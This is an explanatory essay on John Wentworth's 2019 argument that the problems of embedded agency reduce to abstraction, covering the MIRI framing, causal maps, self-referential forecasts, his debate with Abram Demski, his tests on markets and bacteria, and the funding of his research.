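# John Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" and the choice of an alignment research agenda

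## What is embedded agency, and what did the 2019 post claim about it?

"Embedded Agency via Abstraction" is an essay that John Wentworth, then a newly independent researcher, published on 26 August 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI safety. Wentworth claimed that the open problems about agents who live inside the world they act on are mostly problems about abstraction, which means throwing away information about a system while keeping the ability to predict some aspects of it. He expected that once someone understood abstraction in general, solutions to the other problems would "probably just drop out naturally". Wentworth wrote the essay to explain an intuition, not to prove the claim mathematically or defend it socially, and it contains no theorem or experiment. It became the starting point of a longer programme, and episode 15 of the podcast AXRP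 (2022) is an interview with Wentworth about his plan to understand agency through "natural abstractions".

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines AI alignment as the problem a human faces in trying to build an AI system that will reliably help with the human's goals. Agent foundations is the theoretical part of that work, and studies what agents, goals and beliefs are. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wrote in a comment on the forum post *Embedded Agents* that agent foundations relates to the rest of alignment roughly as science relates to engineering. Other researchers, he explained, make a direct plan for aligning an AI system, look for what is wrong with it and try to fix that. His team wanted to build up understanding until the problem looked easier, an approach he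 thought more likely to help if there was plenty of time left.

Demski and Garrabrant argued that alignment needs a better theory of agents because existing theories of rational action describe an agent who stands outside the world, an approximation that gets worse as AI systems get smarter. In their view, developers who build powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts will not understand what they have built. Some researchers go further. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (March 2022), Wentworth described a cluster of researchers who expect no substantive progress on alignment until someone answers questions such as how an agent models a world bigger than itself. He granted that these sound like "weird pseudophilosophical questions" to a newcomer. Plenty of people in the field doubted their importance, and the abstract of *Embedded Agency*, Garriga Alonso's (2019) announcement of a Cambridge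 seminar on the subject, called the theory key to some safety problems only "according to some views".

The work is also hard to check. Alex Altair (2025), who works on agent foundations, wrote in *Agent foundations* that the field doesn't really test models against observations, as scientists do, or derive theorems from axioms, as mathematicians do, and suggested this as one reason many people don't "get" it. So in 2019 there was no standard test for a claim like Wentworth's about which problem underlies the others.

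### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant first set out the problems in a series of illustrated posts in 2018, which they turned into a paper early the next year. According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, they revised every version substantially in August 2020, so the text online today is later than the one Wentworth worked from. They begin with two characters, the first of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can store every candidate and rule out those that don't fit what he sees. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

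Emmy has none of these advantages, because she is part of the world she is trying to change. No controller separates her from it. Her choice is one more fact about the world, and since she will make only one choice, it is unclear what it means to say that another would have been worse. She is smaller than her surroundings, so she can't store even one complete description of them. She can also improve or damage her own mind, because it is made of the same stuff as everything else.

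Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a good mathematical theory of Alexei. AIXI is an idealised learner that considers every computable environment at once. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. It rules out environments that contradict its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no computer could run it, and the theory relies on the agent being bigger than anything it has to learn about. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as AIXI describes Alexei, and they split the task into four subproblems.

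*Decision theory* is the problem of how an embedded agent can compare actions when it will take only one of them. Demski and Garrabrant's example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The usual method is to calculate the expected payoff of each action. But if the agent can read its own program, it may already know that it will take the ten. The probability of taking the five is then zero, so the probability of any result given that it takes the five is 0/0, which is undefined.

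The problem gets worse if the agent uses logical proof instead of probability. Suppose it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. A proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0" would cause the agent to take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because "I take the ten" would be false, and in ordinary logic a false premise implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five, so more thinking doesn't help. Humans manage to take the ten, so something in human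 decision-making avoids the trap, but Demski and Garrabrant could not say what.

*Embedded world-models* is the problem of fitting a useful model of the world inside an agent much smaller than the world. Bayesian learning, the standard account, starts with a set of complete candidate worlds and shifts belief among them as evidence comes in. Emmy is too small to store that set. Even with unlimited storage, she would face a second difficulty, because her model is part of the world it describes and changing the model also changes the world. A cartographer would have the same problem if she had to map the final route of an unfinished road while the builders could see her map and were determined to prove it wrong by building a different route.

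*Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor, or improves itself, and wants the result to keep serving its goals. In alignment, a human builds the successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem from the successor's side by asking the reader to imagine helping a toddler get what the toddler wants. The toddler may seem too irrational to want anything consistently, or may want something that makes sense only within a mistaken picture of the world. The helper could also make the toddler appear to want almost anything by choosing which questions to ask. Good intentions aren't enough, because nobody has defined exactly what helping would mean.

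*Subsystem alignment* is about agents whose parts may have conflicting goals. An agent that builds houses might delegate the stairs to a sub-agent. A sub-agent that cares only about stairs may wreck the house to improve them, but giving it the full goal of building a good house leaves it with a problem as large as the original agent's. Conflicting parts can also arise by accident, when a system searches a huge space of possible programs and the one that scores best turns out to have its own goals.

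The four overlap, and Demski and Garrabrant treat them as views of a single problem. In his essay, Wentworth discussed them roughly in this order and argued that the hard part of each is a question about abstraction.

Some readers doubted that a theory of ideal embedded agents was a sensible goal. One commenter on the forum post *Embedded World-Models* argued that theories of ideal rationality get their content from a standpoint above the agents being judged. They typically describe a rule such as "search through all practical strategies and follow the best", which isn't itself a practical strategy, so no real agent follows it, even approximately. A strong chess player's moves may resemble the advice one would get by polling every possible chess player and weighting each by past results, but the player isn't conducting a poll. Another commenter replied that searching the whole tree of possible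 chess games gives perfect play but is infeasible, whereas searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works rather well. The first commenter answered that one can cut off many different infinite series for π after a few terms, and that some give good estimates and others bad ones. Since all of them are truncations of the same ideal, the ideal can't explain the difference.

The reply is a good objection to any theory that describes an agent without limits and adds the limits later, but it is weaker against a theory that includes them from the start. Wentworth's proposal at least starts in the right place, with a model too small to represent the whole world.

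### Abstraction: the gas and the street map

Wentworth's definition of abstraction starts with a detailed, "concrete" model of some system and an abstract model that leaves out much of the detail. The abstract model counts as an abstraction if one can still use it to reliably predict some aspects of the system. The difficulty is in knowing which details one can leave out without losing those predictions.

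Take a gas in a sealed box. A full classical description of even a few grams would list the position and velocity of something like 10^23 particles, six numbers for each. Physicists throw nearly all of this out and keep a few summary statistics, such as the number of particles N and their average energy. For a simple ideal gas in a box of volume V, that is enough to give the pressure:

pressure = (2/3) × N × (average kinetic energy per particle) / V

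The prediction is extremely precise because pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of particles hitting the walls, so differences between individual particles average out. But N and the average energy aren't enough to predict which particle will hit the left-hand wall next, or where a particular particle will be a second from now.

Wentworth's other main example is a street map of New York City. The city is the *territory* and the model of it is the *map*. He used both terms broadly throughout, so an agent's beliefs are also a map. The street map leaves out street widths, potholes, power lines, water mains, building fronts and stoplights, but it has enough information to answer questions about distance and about which places one can reach from which.

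A question of this kind is a *query*. We answer it from the map and expect the answer to be true of the territory. To do this, we translate "How far is Times Square from the Met?" into "How far apart are the two symbols on the paper, and what is the scale?" If the symbols are 15 centimetres apart on a 1:20,000 map, the places are about three kilometres apart. The same map is useless for working out where to dig without flooding the street, so a construction crew would also want a map of the water mains. Whether a map is good therefore depends on which queries we want to answer.

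Wentworth noted that a compressed map could describe a territory perfectly if the territory had enough symmetry, as an endlessly repeating pattern does. He didn't expect this to help with most real systems, such as the atoms in the streets of New York.

Most abstractions outside mathematics are also inexact. The formula "n+n=2n" generalizes "1+1=2" and "2+2=4" and holds for every number, which Wentworth regarded as an unusual corner case. A computer chip is more typical. Engineers treat a small group of transistors as a logic gate with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1, but the physical signals are voltages. Both 0.01 and 0.02 volts count as 0, and electrical noise occasionally produces the wrong answer. "Tennis" is even less exact. If someone says they are off to play tennis, a friend can predict a good deal about the afternoon without knowing the court, the racket or the opponent. But some activities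 are only sort of tennis, and the category has no sharp boundary. A theory that handled only exact abstractions would miss nearly all the ones an agent in the real world relies on. The only existing field Wentworth knew of that quantified inexact abstraction was statistical mechanics, the physics behind the gas example, especially the physicist E. T. Jaynes's version. He thought Jaynes had many of the pieces but not all of them.

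### Causal models and counterfactuals

The queries that matter most to an agent are about what would happen if it acted, and it can't answer them from correlations alone, however accurate. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, but on nineteen out of twenty days when the street is full of open umbrellas. Seeing the umbrellas is then strong evidence of rain, but if the city made everyone open an umbrella every morning, it would still rain on three days in ten. The statistics show that rain and umbrellas go together, but not that rain causes people to open umbrellas.

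A *causal model* includes this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions, like the city's free umbrellas, and also determines the truth or probability of counterfactuals. A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, the causal model makes it true that if everyone had left their umbrellas at home yesterday, it would still have rained. Some philosophers have tried to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals instead, but forty years of debate have cast doubt on the simple versions, as the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts. Wentworth's argument depends only on using a causal model to evaluate counterfactuals.

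Someone asking about umbrellas and rain is outside the model, but an embedded agent has to ask the same sort of question about itself. Wentworth's example is an agent wondering what would happen if it dropped an apple on a table, when it can see from its own program that it won't. This is the five-and-ten problem again, and it is why he wanted the agent's map to be a causal model that includes the agent's own choices.

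## Do the problems of embedded agency reduce to abstraction?

### Maps smaller than their territories

Wentworth starts from the fact that an embedded agent is smaller than its world, so its map of the world has to leave things out. But a map is useful only if it lets the agent predict something, so the agent needs abstraction. This first step of the argument is hard to dispute.

It is less obvious what a theory of such maps should contain. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth listed six questions that he considered the simplest:

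- Given a process that makes maps, which queries can one reliably answer from the results? Someone who watches a cartographer survey streets should be able to work out that the finished map will be good for distances and useless for water mains.
- Given the correspondence between map and territory, how does one translate a query about the streets into a query about lines on paper, and back again?
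- Given a territory, which kinds of query can one answer from a much smaller map? Wentworth's example was trees, which are similar enough that something with bark and branches probably also has leaves.
- Given a territory and a set of queries, how does one build the map that throws out as much as possible and still gives accurate answers? A map for finding out which places connect to which could drop distances altogether.
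- Given a map and the queries it is good for, which territories might it represent? The same street map would fit a New York with different potholes.
- Given several maps that are good for different queries, how can one use them together consistently, as a construction crew does with a street map and a map of the water mains?

Wentworth wrote that these questions address many of the difficulties Demski and Garrabrant had raised about world-models. One difficulty is that a Bayesian learner needs the true world among its hypotheses. This looks less serious for an agent that only asks whether its map is reliable for certain queries, since no hypothesis has to be right in every detail. But Wentworth made this claim in a single sentence and didn't work through any of the difficulties.

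Answering the fourth question can also take a lot of computation. A commenter pointed out that game theorists have studied it for games with hidden information, such as poker. Poker programs shrink the game by treating similar situations as one, solve the smaller game and use its strategy in the real one. The commenter recalled that finding a near-optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as solving the full game. Kroer and Sandholm (2014) proved a result of this kind in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether, for a given limit on the number of situations, any abstraction of the type they studied keeps the error within a given bound, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete even for one player and a game tree two levels deep, where finding the best strategy is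 easy. Finding the best abstraction can therefore take more computation than solving the original problem.

A good abstraction may still take little computation to find. For some problems limited to one level of the game, Kroer and Sandholm found that a fast method comes within a factor of two of the best possible error bound. In a simplified poker played with two dice, where the higher total wins, they cut 36 situations to eleven, one for each possible total, with an error bound of zero. The commenter concluded that making a map must also not take too much computation, but offered this as a side note and didn't ask Wentworth to change his questions. Wentworth replied that the research sounded relevant and useful. The limit on computation matters more for an embedded agent than for a poker researcher, because the agent has to fit both the map and the map-making inside itself.

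### Maps that change the territory

Wentworth regarded *self-referential* maps, which the cases so far have left out, as the biggest obstacle to a theory of embedded world-models. A map is self-referential when the territory contains it and its predictions affect what happens there. For example, if Google's traffic map shows a quiet route and enough drivers take it, the route fills up and the map is wrong.

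Randomising the advice helps. Suppose a thousand drivers want to cross a river by one of two equally good bridges. If an app sends them all to the north bridge because it is empty, they will jam it. If the app picks a bridge at random for each driver, about five hundred will take each, and no driver could gain by being the only one to switch. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Wentworth also imagined a troll in the transport department who checks the map and closes roads to make it wrong. Randomising helps less against him because, although he can't work out the forecast in advance, he can wait until it appears and then close a road.

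A game needs payoffs, and Wentworth admitted that he hadn't said what the map's payoff was. He expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply it. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, doubted this in the comments. He thought we probably can't just apply the standard of accuracy for ordinary maps to a map that affects its territory, because the mapmaker could then score well by changing the territory.

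Later work on forecasting supports Demski here. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when it does. One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which can itself frighten depositors. In a simplified version, let the chance of a run be 20% plus half of whatever probability the paper prints:

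chance of a run = 0.2 + 0.5 × forecast

The only honest forecast is 40%, since printing 40% makes the chance of a run 40%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard proper rule, this forecast earns an expected score of 0.52. Printing 0% makes the chance 20% and earns 0.60. The forecaster does better by printing a false number that makes the outcome more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, even when there is exactly one honest forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. But they also found that changing the forecaster's goal can make honesty optimal. A forecaster who chooses a number as if it could not change the chance of a run has no reason to move away from 40%. So the theory of ordinary forecasts does suggest a rule for self-referential ones, as Wentworth hoped, but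 finding the version that works requires studying the self-referential case.

Demski's more basic worry was that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads doesn't know how it will land, whereas the app would give each bridge 50% because any definite recommendation would defeat itself. Demski suspected that these might be fundamentally different things, both called "probability". Wentworth was more confident that the right notion would look like probability, and thought the field lacked an interpretation that covered both uses. He expected the key to be throwing away information, and gave an example with dice.

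### Forgetting the sum of two dice

Someone who rolls two dice might try to forget everything about their sum while remembering as much as possible about the roll. Remembering only the difference doesn't work. If the roll was (3, 5), the difference of two rules out every odd total, as well as 2 and 12.

No fixed rule works either. Only one roll, (1, 1), adds up to 2, so a fixed rule would always turn a total of 2 into the same final belief. To hide the total, the rule would have to turn every other roll into that belief too, and the agent would then have forgotten everything about the roll.

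Another commenter found a solution that uses chance. For each possible total, pick a random pair of dice with that total. Then replace the pair for 8 with the real roll, (3, 5). Wentworth added that the agent should also give each pair the probability that its total had before the roll. One possible result is:

| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
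| Pair | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (1,5) | (4,3) | (3,5) | (6,3) | (5,5) | (5,6) | (6,6) |
| Probability | 1/36 | 2/36 | 3/36 | 4/36 | 5/36 | 6/36 | 5/36 | 4/36 | 3/36 | 2/36 | 1/36 |

The probabilities add up to 36/36, and each matches the prior. For example, five of the 36 possible rolls add up to 8, and the table gives 8 a probability of 5/36. The choice of pairs doesn't reveal the total either, because (3, 5) looks like any other random pair that adds up to 8. But the agent has kept some information about the roll. Its probability for the real roll has risen from 1/36 to 5/36, and if someone later tells it that the total was 8, it can read (3, 5) from the table.

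A roll of two dice carries log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits of information, of which the total accounts for about 3.27. The method keeps all of the remaining 1.90 bits, but it requires the agent to have seen both dice. Someone who sees only one of two coins and wants to forget the total number of heads has to forget that coin completely, because any remaining evidence that it landed heads would also make two heads more likely.

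The example shows that an agent may need to randomise its own beliefs even when it has no opponent, which makes it more plausible that the two kinds of probability have a common root, as Wentworth suggests. But the dice don't react to what the agent believes, so the example doesn't address the case that worried Demski.

### Acting from a map

Wentworth turned next to decision theory. An agent that maximises expected utility compares E[u(x)] for each of its options, where x is the outcome of taking that option, u(x) is how much the agent values that outcome, and E is an average weighted by its beliefs. Those beliefs are its map, which is smaller than the territory, and the agent has to use it to evaluate options it will never take. Wentworth concluded that the map and the territory should both be causal models, that counterfactuals on the map should correspond to counterfactuals in the territory,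 and that the agent must be able to recognise which parts of the map represent its own computations and actions.

Matching the counterfactuals can be difficult. In *Cartographic Processes*, posted the next day, Wentworth gave a simple example, in which we lump the air molecules in a room together and call the result a gas with a temperature, and a harder one, a thermostat. The useful map of a thermostat has one arrow, from the dial setting to the room's temperature. Physically, the temperature affects a sensor, the sensor affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature, in a loop. The one-arrow map is still right about interventions. If we turn up the dial, the room gets warmer, and if we light a fire, the dial stays where it is. Wentworth conjectured that some combination of lumping things together and processes like the thermostat can explain every match between a causal map and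 a causal territory. He called the conjecture informal, and that December, in *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, he still listed feedback control as a test case for a theory he was trying to build.

Solving the five-and-ten problem depends mostly on self-recognition. An agent with a causal map can set "my action" to taking the five, then to taking the ten, and read off five dollars and ten dollars without ever dividing by zero. But it must first find the part of the map that stands for its action, and it is unclear which part that is for an agent without a boundary. Wentworth required a theory to handle self-recognition but gave no method for it.

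One commenter doubted that there was any fact about where an agent ends. They asked whether a knee reflex was part of the agent, and said that a bedroom arranged to encourage reading felt more like "me optimising" than being startled by a loud noise did. Wentworth replied that the boundary can be flexible, and that on the output side it includes whatever the agent assumes it controls when it plans, which may include a car while the agent is driving it. This describes a driver reasonably well, but an agent can be wrong about what it controls, and the definition would build that mistake into the boundary.

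### Maps of map-makers

Wentworth called self-improvement the same problem "on hard mode". Here the territory contains the whole process that produces the map, and the agent wants to change that process to produce better maps. For a street map, the process includes the surveyors, their equipment and the printing. When another commenter asked whether a video camera counts as a map-maker, Wentworth answered that he meant everything along the causal path, from the light source and the objects reflecting the light to whatever interprets the recording.

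The danger is that the agent's goals are written in terms of its old map. A driver told to keep to the red roads will take the wrong ones if red meant "main road" on the old map and means "unpaved" on the new one. The agent must translate the goal, and may discover that the goal never referred to anything real. Wentworth proposed starting with a theory of abstraction between causal models, including maps that contain themselves, and only then asking what would happen if one changed the map-maker.

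Subsystems add two more requirements. An agent that wants its parts to share its goals needs a map that represents its own inner workings, including the map-making. Wentworth inferred from this that the theory must be computable, at least loosely speaking, with no appeal to oracles or nonconstructive existence proofs. Some of the parts may also be agents, so the theory needs algorithms that can find other map-makers in the territory. Wentworth pointed out that alignment needs these algorithms anyway, since we would like to point an AI system at a human and tell it to work out what that human values.

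Finding a map-maker means deciding which physical systems carry out which computations. Philosophers have long worried that almost any object can be described as running almost any program, given enough freedom in labelling its states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) discusses David Chalmers's answer, which is that the causal relations among the object's parts must mirror the steps of the program, and proposes a precise notion of causal abstraction to define this mirroring. This independently supports Wentworth's view that abstraction is central to the problem. An agent would still need a way to search the world for systems that meet this standard.

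### Does abstraction come first?

Wentworth thought that abstraction not only appears in all these problems but is a prerequisite for the others, and that they aren't prerequisites for it. His best argument concerns decision theory. We can't state what an embedded agent's options are worth without a causal map of a larger world, but we can study such maps without deciding how an agent should treat copies of itself, so he left the question of copies for later.

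Wentworth gave less support for his claim that solutions to the other problems would "drop out". That would require the theory of ordinary maps to determine the theory of self-referential ones, and whatever remained to be easy. He said he expected the first and called the second an intuition. He also conceded that some questions about self-improvement don't inherently involve abstraction, such as how an agent could make its code run faster without changing what it does, or modify its own decision theory. He thought these usually seemed easier, but didn't argue for it.

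Demski knew of precedents for this sort of luck. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more calculation, turned out to handle self-reference well once its designers had secured other properties they wanted. The philosopher Hartry Field worked on the sorites paradox, about when a shrinking heap stops being a heap, and ended up with a theory of self-referential truth. But in both cases the solution to the simpler problem already looked strange, since logical induction meant leaving the Bayesian framework and Field had to give up classical logic and some intuitions about map and territory.

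Even if one problem depends on another, researchers may need to look at the first to know what a solution to the second requires. Wentworth reasoned this way when he required the theory of abstraction to be causal because of decision theory, and computable because of subsystems. Demski thought that someone might find the right notion by studying ordinary maps alone, but that self-reference provides "significantly more constraints and thus significantly more guidance". Without it, many tempting simplifications are available.

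Wentworth therefore made a good case that a theory of embedded agency will include a theory of abstraction, but a much weaker case that the rest of the theory will follow from abstraction. The forecasting results count against the second claim, because the ordinary standard of accuracy failed once forecasts affected events.

### A single decision or a process over time

Demski and Wentworth also disagreed about what an agent is. Wentworth pictured the universe as a giant circuit and an agent as a finite piece of it that takes in information, calculates for a while and makes a single decision directed at a goal. This is *one-shot* agency. Demski suggested that an agent is more like a flow through a fluid. In *dynamic* agency, a system repeatedly takes in data and acts, and it improves over time.

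Demski's main reason was that a limited agent can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, so we can't reasonably demand that it get any particular decision right, only that it generally move in the right direction. He also doubted that one-shot agents ever appear without a learning process behind them, except by an unlikely accident. He considered robust delegation, the problem of building a successor that keeps serving one's goals, central to existential risk from AI, whereas Wentworth had put it off as the harder problem.

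Wentworth said that Demski had largely convinced him of the importance of these issues, but he still wanted to start with one-shot agency. A dynamic agent could then be a process that produces a series of effective one-shot agents. He didn't expect anyone to make significant progress by starting with the process. He gave the example of cats. We need evolution to explain how cats came to pursue goals, but people knew that cats pursue goals, and had some idea of what they want and can learn, long before anyone had heard of evolution.

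The example shows that people can recognise an agent without knowing where it came from. It is weaker evidence about which theory to develop first, because the same people had no theory of one-shot agency either.

Demski replied that Wentworth had overstated the case. In conversation, Wentworth had compared the behaviour of a single-celled organism to gradient descent, a method of training neural networks through repeated small improvements, and Demski thought this sounded more dynamic than static. He added that cats don't get everything right on the first try either. Researchers had also discussed the static picture much more, so he thought easy discoveries were more likely on the dynamic side. He said he might have called the static picture essentially solved by *reflective oracles*. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device,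 and they randomise where a definite answer would create a paradox. He then partly retracted this, because reflective oracles assume unlimited computing power and nobody had a good static account of an agent that hasn't yet worked out the consequences of its beliefs.

Demski also admitted a weakness in his own approach. Theories of learning tend to describe what happens in the long run and leave out finite problems, whereas we would like a guarantee that an agent won't make a catastrophic mistake while it learns. Improvement over time doesn't help if the first error is fatal, so Wentworth had some reason to insist on understanding the single decision.

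Demski and Wentworth didn't settle the matter. Demski told Wentworth to continue if he was making progress and said he had no sense that studying abstraction in the static setting was a mistake, but he suspected that they still disagreed about substance as well as emphasis. Wentworth's later work moved some way towards Demski's concern. His 2022 interview with AXRP also covered *selection theorems*, results about the kinds of agents that processes such as evolution or training tend to produce.

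## Why did Wentworth choose this problem, and why was it funded?

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, when he was about 26. He recalled in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (November 2021) that he had researched some problems about agency before he left, and that he tried a few things over the next year before settling on alignment. He had no graduate degree, but he had followed MIRI's work since college.

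Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast in 2022 that his questions came from biology and economics. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* collects information, models its surroundings and makes decisions, but their working models of the cell are systems of equations with no beliefs or goals in them. He wanted a mathematical way to get from the equations to the beliefs and goals.

Wentworth's recollection of how he chose his career agrees with what he wrote at the time. In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* (2019), he asked how to extract a model of the world and a set of goals from a complete description of a bacterium, a financial market, a human brain or a trained neural network. A computational biology professor he had worked with replied, "Isn't that, like, the entire problem of biology?" In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (September 2019), he wrote that his interest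 in embedded agents originally came from wanting to describe systems like these.

In 2019 he also attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, where he proposed research directions to MIRI's researchers. He published "Embedded Agency via Abstraction" on 26 August, and on 8 October he wrote in a comment that abstraction had been his largest research focus "for the past month or so". He seems to have settled on abstraction at about the time he wrote the essay. He received his first grant, which funded this work, on 22 November, less than three months after publishing the essay.

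Wentworth told AXRP that he came to abstraction by trying to say what an agent is. No physical barrier separates an agent from its environment, so the boundary has to come from how we divide up the world, which makes an agent itself an abstraction. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this doesn't mean we need a theory of abstraction. "Agent" is also a word, he said, but we can study agents without worrying much about the philosophy of language. Wentworth granted that physicists had defined force and pressure without a theory of abstraction, and that the same might be possible for agency. But researchers weren't finding the definitions quickly, and he expected a general theory of abstraction to speed them up. He noted that even Claude Shannon, whom he called a once-in-fifty-years genius, had needed ten years to work out the few concepts behind information theory. Wentworth's claim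 in the interview is weaker than the one in his 2019 essay, which treated abstraction as a prerequisite for a theory of agency, not just a way to reach one faster.

### Trying theories of agency on markets and bacteria

By early October 2019 Wentworth had written up a general strategy for this kind of research. Researchers apply the best existing theory of agents to a real system that seems to have goals. If the theory fits, they have learned something about the system. If it doesn't, they find out which assumption failed and generalise the theory to cover the new case. The result must still be a theory of effective goal-seeking, so a good description of human mistakes wouldn't qualify.

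Wentworth had already tried this on financial markets. According to *coherence theorems*, a system that nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising expected utility. It is very hard to make free money from a financial market, so a market should have a utility function. He tried to work out what it was and found that markets don't generally have one.

For example, suppose Alice always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in Apple shares and one-third in Google, Bob does the reverse, and together they hold 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, half of their combined wealth is in each company, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If Alice has three-quarters of the wealth, then 7/12 of the total is in Apple and 5/12 in Google, so an Apple share is worth 1.4 Google shares. The market holds the same 300 shares in both cases but will accept different trades, depending on how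 earlier trades divided the wealth. An agent with a fixed utility function over its shares would want the same price both times.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* identifies the assumption that fails, which is that a system never passes up a series of trades that would leave it better off. A system might refuse to trade one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuse to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. It loses nothing by refusing, but it would have gained a mushroom by accepting both trades. Markets sometimes pass up gains like this, so a market that can't be exploited doesn't necessarily have a utility function.

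In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2019), the economists Jackson and Yariv showed that for many commonly used kinds of preferences, no single agent with preferences of the same kind can represent a whole population. This is narrower than Wentworth's claim, since it leaves open whether an agent with some other kind of preferences could. Wentworth claimed more generally that a system with internal state, such as a market's distribution of wealth, behaves like a committee of agents. He later revisited this in *Why Not Subagents?*, alternatively titled "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". As that title suggests, a market may behave like a single agent when traders can make every contract they want.

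The second test used *E. coli*, which finds sugar by chemotaxis. The cell tracks the sugar concentration as it swims, and if the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction instead of continuing ahead. Wentworth searched a set of equations that researchers had fitted to this behaviour for a *naive Bayes* model, one of the simplest probabilistic models, in which a single hidden cause explains several otherwise unrelated observations. The equations for matching the model to the cell's chemistry were linear, so a computer could solve them.

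But Wentworth reported in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that the solution was "extremely numerically unstable", meaning that tiny changes in the data produce very different answers. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 give x = 1 and y = 1, but changing 2.001 to 2.002 gives x = 0 and y = 2. Wentworth concluded that his definition of "contains a world-model" had left out some constraints. One possible constraint was that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its environment, and he regarded how they correspond as a central question about abstraction.

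Wentworth had finished the market test by early October 2019 and described it as one of his starting points, so it could have influenced his choice. But it led him to committees of agents and gave him little reason to study abstraction. The *E. coli* result does point to abstraction, but it probably came too late to influence him. In December 2023 he dated it only to "a few years back", and in October 2019 he was still recommending the naive Bayes approach as his main, if incomplete, answer to how to tell objectively which model a system uses. He also said that the idea was "stable under approximation", which he probably wouldn't have written if he had already seen the *E. coli* test fail.

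Wentworth's reasons for the general strategy were mostly practical. Theorists easily lose touch with the world and end up just manipulating symbols, and studying real systems prevents this. The strategy is also very likely to produce some progress, because a failure exposes a gap in the theory and provides an example that helps fix it. It is directly relevant to alignment, too. An AI system meant to help humans needs to know what they want, and working out what a bacterium wants looks like a simpler version of that task. The work also requires biology, economics, machine learning and neuroscience as well as mathematics. Wentworth bet that few people had explored this combination, so large discoveries would remain for anyone with the right background.

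Wentworth also considered the objection that bacteria and markets don't plan changes to their own minds, so a theory based on them will miss what is most dangerous about advanced AI. He granted that the theory would probably be incomplete, but replied that nobody discovers general relativity before Newtonian gravity. He argued that we should start with the agents around us, since we don't understand even those, and that any later theory will have to agree with this one where it works.

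This order of work is reasonable if self-modification is an extension of ordinary agency. But Newton's theory was valuable on its own for two centuries, while a theory of agents that leaves out self-modification may be of little use for the systems that most worry alignment researchers. In September 2019 Wentworth had written that the whole class of robust delegation problems was "only tangentially relevant" to existing agents.

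### Who paid, and what convinced them

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, gave Wentworth $30,000 in November 2019 to develop a theory of abstraction for embedded agency. His proposal included his method of using real-world systems for quick feedback. Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, wrote that MIRI researchers had been excited by the directions Wentworth proposed at the summer programme, and that several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. Habryka also cited top researchers' engagement with Wentworth's posts on the AI Alignment Forum as "one of the main reasons for this grant".

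Habryka didn't say whether he thought embedded agency reduces to abstraction. He may have had a view and left it out, since he warned that the fund had been too busy to write its usual detailed explanations. The fund was clearly not supporting only one theory, since in the same round it gave another $30,000 to Daniel Demski (a different person from Abram Demski) for agent foundations research that would begin with a paper on the foundations of decision theory. Wentworth had argued three months earlier that new decision theories should wait for a theory of abstraction.

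The fund explained its 2021 grant more fully. That April, it paid Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that many different minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same concepts. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it.

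Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, made the case for the grant. He expected a better understanding of abstraction to help researchers understand how AI models work internally. He also thought the hypothesis mattered for strategy. If a trained model naturally picks up the concepts humans use, including the ones we use to say what we want, there is some chance that it will turn out aligned more or less by default. But he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his estimate of that chance much.

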